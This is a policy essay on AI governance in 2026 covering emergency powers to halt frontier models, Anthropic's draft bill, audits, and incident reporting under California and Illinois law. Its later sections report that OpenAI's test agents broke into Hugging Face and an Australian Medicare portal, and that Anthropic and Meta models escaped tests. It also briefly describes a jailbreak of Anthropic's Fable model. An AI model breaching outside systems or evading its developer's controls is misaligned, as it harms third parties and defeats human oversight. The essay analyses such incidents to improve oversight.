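LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two committees on 23 July and records no vote. At the end of November, Trahan had not released the text of her new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that she may advance it without Obernolte. In January, Democrats will take control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed by then must start again. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the president can veto it, so a federal floor is much more likely to pass the House than to become law soon.

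### An export control used as an off switch

The federal government has already stopped two models without a law written for the purpose. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let officials test frontier models before release. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two models it had already released.

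According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter it received on 12 June 2026 ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

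Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws Fable found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government did not publish evidence to contradict its account.

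Commerce appears to have used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful, because the letter required a licence for the models themselves. Customers who use Fable receive its answers, but the model stays on the company's servers.

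Whether or not the courts would have upheld the letter, export controls did not suit the problem. They determine who may have a technology, but a jailbreak makes a model more dangerous in anyone's hands, including an American criminal's. The letter stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving U.S. citizens who knew the jailbreak. The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the models, though the company might have needed those engineers to fix the fault.

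The decision also involved little procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

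Anthropic alone thus ended up under something close to the licensing arrangement that the June order had disclaimed. The Department of War was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. There is no evidence that the dispute influenced Commerce, but outsiders could not check without published reasons. Defenders of the letter can argue that officials who fear a serious cyberattack can't wait for Congress to write a better law. That argument would justify a short emergency order, but not keeping the reasons secret after the emergency had passed.

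### Who could stop a model

Members of Congress have since proposed several powers specifically for this purpose. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft, the June order and the European Union's existing law.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Review and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | The developer, which may give officials up to 30 days' early access | None | Officials cannot delay a release |
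| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing at Commerce; court review only after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident outside structured testing | Must first consult Commerce and intelligence officials |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA), before release | Every covered model, with a focus on cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | 30 days, with a possible 30 more; the developer may release if the government misses the deadline |
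| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, from listed causes | A judge decides before the model stops |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When "necessary and appropriate", with no harm threshold | EU courts, after the decision |

The European powers are the only ones in the table that already have legal force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers apply to the European market. If an American company trains a dangerous model and uses it only in its own offices in California, the Commission can do little.

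The main attraction of NSA review is that it would come before the public was exposed to a model. But Anthropic says that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so early testing would not necessarily have prevented the events of June. The rule that lets a developer release a model if the government is late protects companies from endless delay, but it also means an agency with too few testers would let models through unexamined.

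The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap, in that it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents in structured testing.

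The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and even development. Commerce could immediately issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce another 30 to decide. Commerce could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it with a new finding each time. Anyone who broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

Courts could not review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The suspension of Fable lasted 18 days, so Commerce could have imposed the same suspension under this bill without justifying it to a judge. But it would have had to state its reasons, say what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days.

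The bill would let Commerce stop a model because of an "imminent" catastrophic risk even if the disaster might be years away. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material possibility of mass harm, and only that possibility has to be "present or impending." No other federal body, including the president, could stop a model on that ground, but an official could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping the model away from foreign rivals.

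### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. Under the draft's main rule, as summarised in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency or officer could suspend one. Commerce could do this only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

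The blogger thezvi collected reactions to the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, objected that Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would give its view no deference. The judge would also have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the draft might also stop state courts from suspending dangerous models, leaving people with less protection than they have now. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, quoted Anthropic's statement from June that Congress should not preempt state law without a rigorous federal regime, and considered the draft weaker than that standard.

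Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and federal rule-making. He could see why, since those are the two powers a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had experienced something like that in 2026, and it also has a commercial interest in limiting executive power.

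thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. He said that the harm thresholds came from California law, and that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial. But he accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses that power. He promised to revise the preemption clause so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He also said that the draft would leave export controls in place. If so, Commerce could still do what it did in June, and the promise that only a judge may stop a model would protect companies less than it appears to.

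Thezvi answered that the government has to be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. But a judge can grant a temporary order within hours, so the bigger problem is how much proof the judge needs. Suppose evaluators warn that a model can help novices make a pathogen. If they are right, each day online carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 20,000 people, or 20 expected deaths. At $5 million per life, the expected loss is $100 million a day. If each day offline costs customers and the developer $20 million, stopping the model is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. If the attack would kill 200,000 people, that threshold falls to 2 per cent.

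If a judge required the warning to be more likely right than wrong, the judge would refuse many orders worth making. Legislators could instead tell the judge to require less proof when the possible harm is greater. They could also let Commerce stop a model for three days on its own authority, with the order lapsing unless a judge extended it. This would let the government act at once but require it to defend its reasons before keeping a model offline for weeks.

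### Risks that need agreement between countries

A government can deal with many AI harms alone. The Netherlands doesn't need a treaty to stop its tax office from scoring people by nationality, and California can regulate the chatbots its children use. Domestic law is much weaker against a pathogen recipe from an open-weight model published abroad, or a model that escapes its developer's control and spreads through foreign networks. Competition between countries is even harder to address, because each may be willing to slow AI development only if the others do.

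A stop order can also affect people abroad. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards, yet British customers lost the model on the same evening as everyone else. Allied governments could agree to warn one another before issuing such an order and to share the evidence for it. Each could still keep control over companies in its own territory.

The United States and China have made a modest start. In November 2024, their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

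If an American company's agent broke into Chinese hospital computers by accident, officials in Washington could use an incident channel to tell Beijing before it took the intrusion for an attack. However, a dialogue doesn't give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres or to halt a model. An agreement to limit training would need a right like that, because neither government would trust the other's word. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but they would find it harder to tell what the chips were computing.

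The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a place to discuss AI, including those that have no frontier developer and might be overlooked at richer countries' summits. Neither body can make binding rules or inspect a company. The Security Council can bind member states, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it could act against a dangerous model only if both governments agreed.

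## Checking compliance and learning from incidents

Even if a government can order a company to stop a model, it still has to find out that something is wrong with the model, and most of the evidence is on the company's computers. Outsiders can read what the company publishes, collect incident reports, send in an auditor, or keep an evaluator inside the company all year. California requires published reports and incident reports, Illinois will add a yearly audit from 2028, and Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let evaluators in.

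| Means | Who pays | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | The developer | Anyone, except for redacted passages | A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports to government | The developer writes them and the state reviews them; in Illinois, large developers cover the state's costs | Officials, who may pass them to legislators and the governor | The same in California; in Illinois, up to $3 million for repeat violations; no fine for smaller developers in either state |
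| Yearly audit in Illinois | The developer | The developer sees everything; the public and the state see a redacted copy | Up to $1 million for skipping the audit, then $3 million; no automatic penalty for a bad result |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the company's agreement with the evaluator | Depends on the same agreement | No legal penalty for breaking the pledge |

### What developers publish

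California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires little more in a smaller developer's transparency report on a new model than the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

Readers can compare these reports with the developer's safety framework. If the developer promised to test whether its model can help with pathogens, for example, readers can check whether the report gives a result. It's much harder to tell from a report whether a test was any good. One company might ask its model ten easy questions, and another might spend three months trying to defeat its model's safeguards, yet both could report that they found no serious danger.

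Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must normally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions later. The statute bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But only the attorney general can sue over a false statement, and outsiders who can't see the original test results will rarely have grounds to complain.

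### Reports to the government

A frontier developer in California has 15 days from discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) at one point describes the shorter deadline as covering any incident that involves death or serious injury. The statute applies that deadline only to harm that has yet to happen, so if a model causes a death and staff then switch it off, the developer may have the full 15 days.

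Illinois developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. That period starts when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's starts later, when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could spend weeks investigating before it says that it has discovered anything.

Both states define critical safety incidents the same way, and three of the four kinds require actual harm. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

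The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. Legislators and the governor may receive them, according to CalMatters (2025), but possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires this summary to be anonymous and aggregated. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep a company anonymous.

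Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials must review only the reports from developers. If a company finds an AI agent in its systems and reports it, the report might therefore never be reviewed. Every frontier developer has to report critical incidents, but the penalty clauses in both states cover only large developers. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue could hide a fatal loss of control without owing a fine under either act.

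### Audits in Illinois and California

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the yearly audit in Illinois as part of a wider move from companies reporting on themselves to outsiders verifying those reports.

From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make the auditor read them on the premises and forbid note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties and describes any material deviation.

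The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also gets the redacted copy, and the act lets the developer keep its redactions even if the attorney general asks for the report. The developer therefore sees more of the findings than its regulator does. Legislators could fix this by requiring that the full report go to the attorney general in confidence. They have already exempted unredacted reports from public records requests.

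The audit also can't make up for a weak framework, since a developer that set itself a lax risk limit and kept to it would pass.

Two California acts that became law on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Under one of them, SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risk. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the act a "first-in-the-nation framework". That is fair for a system of state designation, but Illinois had mandated independent audits two months earlier.

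A developer might still pay for an assessment to help it in court. An early version of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is much better for claimants, because a family whose child was harmed by a certified chatbot won't start the trial with a presumption against them.

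The other act, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of companies' compliance with state AI law must register. Auditors must describe their methods but don't have to pass an examination (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They can't audit their own work, and for 12 months they can't assign anyone to audit a former employer if that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

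Legislators weakened one safeguard. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after finishing the audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it is done.

The audit report goes to the audited company, and no one has to publish it or send it to the state. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. But people who never see the audit report have little basis for complaining that an audit was careless.

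Business groups objected to the register for a different reason. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing has no objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's account of a committee hearing. The signed text partly allows for this, since it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Her objection is a good reason not to treat registration as proof of quality, but a weaker reason to have no register, because a list of auditors and their methods would help people see where standards are missing.

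### When a company chooses its auditor

Illinois and California both let companies choose and pay their auditors, as most countries do for company accounts. The usual warning about this arrangement is the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, though one scandal can't show how often it goes wrong. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

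Larger studies of financial auditing disagree about which part of the relationship between auditor and client causes harm. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox studied British companies that kept or replaced their auditors. He estimated that they would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite choice, which suggests that companies can get a better opinion by choosing whether to switch auditors. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from extra work such as consulting were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. The researchers suggested that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation kept auditors honest.

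The best experiment comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

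The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from assignment, payment or rechecking. Measurements of dust from a chimney are also easier to repeat than judgements about a model. But AI auditors probably have a stronger motive to please their clients than financial auditors do. An audit firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, whereas a specialist with three frontier developers as clients would lose a third of its income if one left.

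Rechecking matters even under stricter rules. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Its inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. The board picks riskier audits, so the overall rate is likely lower, but without the inspections these failures would probably have gone unnoticed.

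Illinois could adopt most of the Gujarat design with modest changes. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign auditors at random from an approved list. Companies would object that an assigned firm might not understand their models or might leak their secrets. The state could address this by vetting firms before listing them and letting a developer reject one for a stated conflict of interest.

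### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit can miss a lot because a developer may train, test and release several models between audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators within the company. In September 2026, ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment.

Embedded evaluators could examine a model before release and hear about problems that never reach a formal report, but working beside the people they judge could compromise their independence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has managed this risk since the late 1970s by stationing inspectors at power plants and rotating them out after at most seven years. Plant owners cover the cost through fees, but the commission employs the inspectors.

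Inspectors with permanent access can still miss important problems. Dozens of federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its London traders lost about $6 billion. An evaluator based at OpenAI would also need to know which of many experiments to look at.

No law backs the pledges, and Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development seven months before it made this one. Evaluators may also lack protection if they speak out. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a developer's own safety staff, but they don't clearly cover people employed by an outside organisation who do the same work alongside them. A state that wants embedded evaluators to be useful should extend whistleblower protection to them and void any contract that stops them from reporting a danger to a regulator.

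### The Hugging Face break-in

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

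The victim therefore announced the incident four days before OpenAI knew that it had caused the break-in. OpenAI had designed the test, chosen the safeguards and run the agents, so it had the best chance of preventing the break-in and of noticing it. Once OpenAI knew of its part, it disclosed it quickly. If the break-in had been a critical safety incident, California would have given OpenAI until 4 August to report it.

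But it probably wasn't one. Three of the four kinds require an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, is the closest match. Broadband Breakfast quotes OpenAI saying the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so the company could say the test was meant to provoke such behaviour. A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack a practice target, not to escape its control. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

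*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's finding that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules then in force. The EU's voluntary code comes closer to covering it, because signatories, including OpenAI, must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is injured. It's less clear how this requirement applies to a model that wasn't yet available outside the company.

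No authority had to approve OpenAI's account of what happened. On 26 August, the company published its report alongside separate ones from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. The response in Congress included the AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes structured testing and so might not have covered the same incident. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission later confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

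On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. According to Constantin, the proposal would require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. An incident would mean conduct that could get past a third party's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security controls. The legislative session ended ten days later, which left little time to amend the act.

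The proposal would fill the main gap, because it covers unreleased models and incidents that injure no one. But its definition of an incident is still narrow. It might not cover a model that escaped its test and spent a week on the open internet without breaking into anything, or one that deleted a hospital's records without reading them. Drafters could cover both cases by requiring a report whenever a model leaves the limits its developer set or changes someone else's system without permission.

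### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. This went undiscovered until August, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September, at least 72 days after the agents gained access.

OpenAI gave notice between 10 and 40 days after its discovery, depending on when in August it made the discovery. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if the discovery came on or after 26 August, and it would have missed a 72-hour deadline whatever the date.

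Neither American deadline would have helped Australia much. Both laws require developers to notify state officials, who may pass reports to legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but nobody has to tell a foreign government or the organisation that the model entered. Data-breach laws don't reliably fill this gap, because they usually require whoever held the data to report the breach, and that organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The developer should have to notify the affected organisation directly, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that its model was responsible.

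### Why near misses matter

An incident can show that a safeguard doesn't work even if nobody is hurt. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a developer's containment is good, meaning an agent escapes in one test out of 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it is poor, meaning an agent escapes in one test out of 50. Over 100 tests, the chance of at least one escape is about 10 per cent if the containment is good and 87 per cent if it is poor. A report of at least one escape should raise the regulator's estimate that the containment is poor from 10 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the law requires reports only after an injury, the regulator's estimate may stay at 10 per cent until somebody is hurt.

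Other developers can learn from the report too. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, as Constantin notes. Anthropic's dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Several companies had apparently made related mistakes without knowing about one another's. If any of them had shared a warning in the spring, OpenAI might have tightened its tests before July.

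Aviation learned from a crash that airlines need to share warnings about near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. People report because the FAA, which could punish them, doesn't receive their names. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

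AI would need a somewhat different reporting scheme from aviation's. An anonymous report about a flight is hard to trace because thousands of flights are alike, but a report about a frontier model's escape could identify its developer even without a name. Pilots also have a personal reason to report dangers because they are on board the plane, while a developer may suffer more from the publicity than from the danger. Voluntary reporting would probably work for individual employees but not for companies, which should have a legal duty to report.

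The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses would discourage developers from complying with such a duty. Legislators could instead fine developers heavily for hiding a near miss but not for having one, and still let injured people claim compensation. This gives up some of the financial pressure Weil wanted, but regulators need to know about a risk before they can put a price on it.

### Burden, secrecy and too many reports

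Companies can fairly object that a lower threshold would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Banking supports their objection. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, many more than investigators could follow up. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of Crying Wolf* (2011) shows how large fines for missed reports can make this worse. Banks report every doubtful transaction to protect themselves, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

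The definition of a reportable incident largely determines how much work it takes to review the reports. Suppose five developers each run a million agent tests a year, and their monitoring flags one test in 1,000. If they had to report every flagged test, there would be 5,000 reports a year. At four hours each, reviewing them would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time officials. If developers had to report only the tests in which an agent reached an outside system, and those were one in 100 of the flagged tests, there would be 50 reports, which one official could review in five or six weeks.

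The need to protect sensitive details is a better reason to limit who reads incident reports than to avoid writing them. A detailed account of how a model got past a safeguard could help criminals, or another model trained on it. Officials could keep the technical details confidential, warn other developers within days, and publish the date, the company and the type of failure once the company has fixed the fault. California's yearly summary would reach other developers too late to prevent the same mistake, even if it contained enough detail to be useful.

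Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that keeps few records will discover and report fewer incidents, and may look safer than a more careful rival. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would address this, provided somebody checks that the monitoring works. An auditor could plant harmless test incidents and count how many the developer notices.

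### Signs that an arrangement is failing

One warning sign is that victims keep disclosing incidents before developers do, as Hugging Face did. A regulator could record who noticed each incident first, and how many days the developer and the victim each took to notice it. If developers' monitoring is working, developers should usually notice first.

A very low incident count is just as suspicious. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's first yearly incident report is due on 1 January 2027. It will cover a year in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped from tests. If none of those events met the legal definition of a critical safety incident, the report could correctly list none for California.

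Audits that never find fault deserve the same suspicion. If five developers each had a 20 per cent chance of a material failure in any year, the chance that 15 honest and competent audits over three years would all find no failures is 0.8¹⁵, about 3.5 per cent. Either the companies are much more careful than this assumes or the auditors are missing failures. Rechecking a few audits at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would show which.

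Some duties may fail without anyone noticing because nobody can enforce them. A drafter can find these by asking, for each duty, which official could bring a case, what the penalty would be, and how the official would learn of the breach. The California and Illinois acts provide no fine for a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident. No official could bring a case over the pledges on embedded evaluators, so the first visible sign of failure may be that an evaluator leaves and the company doesn't replace them.
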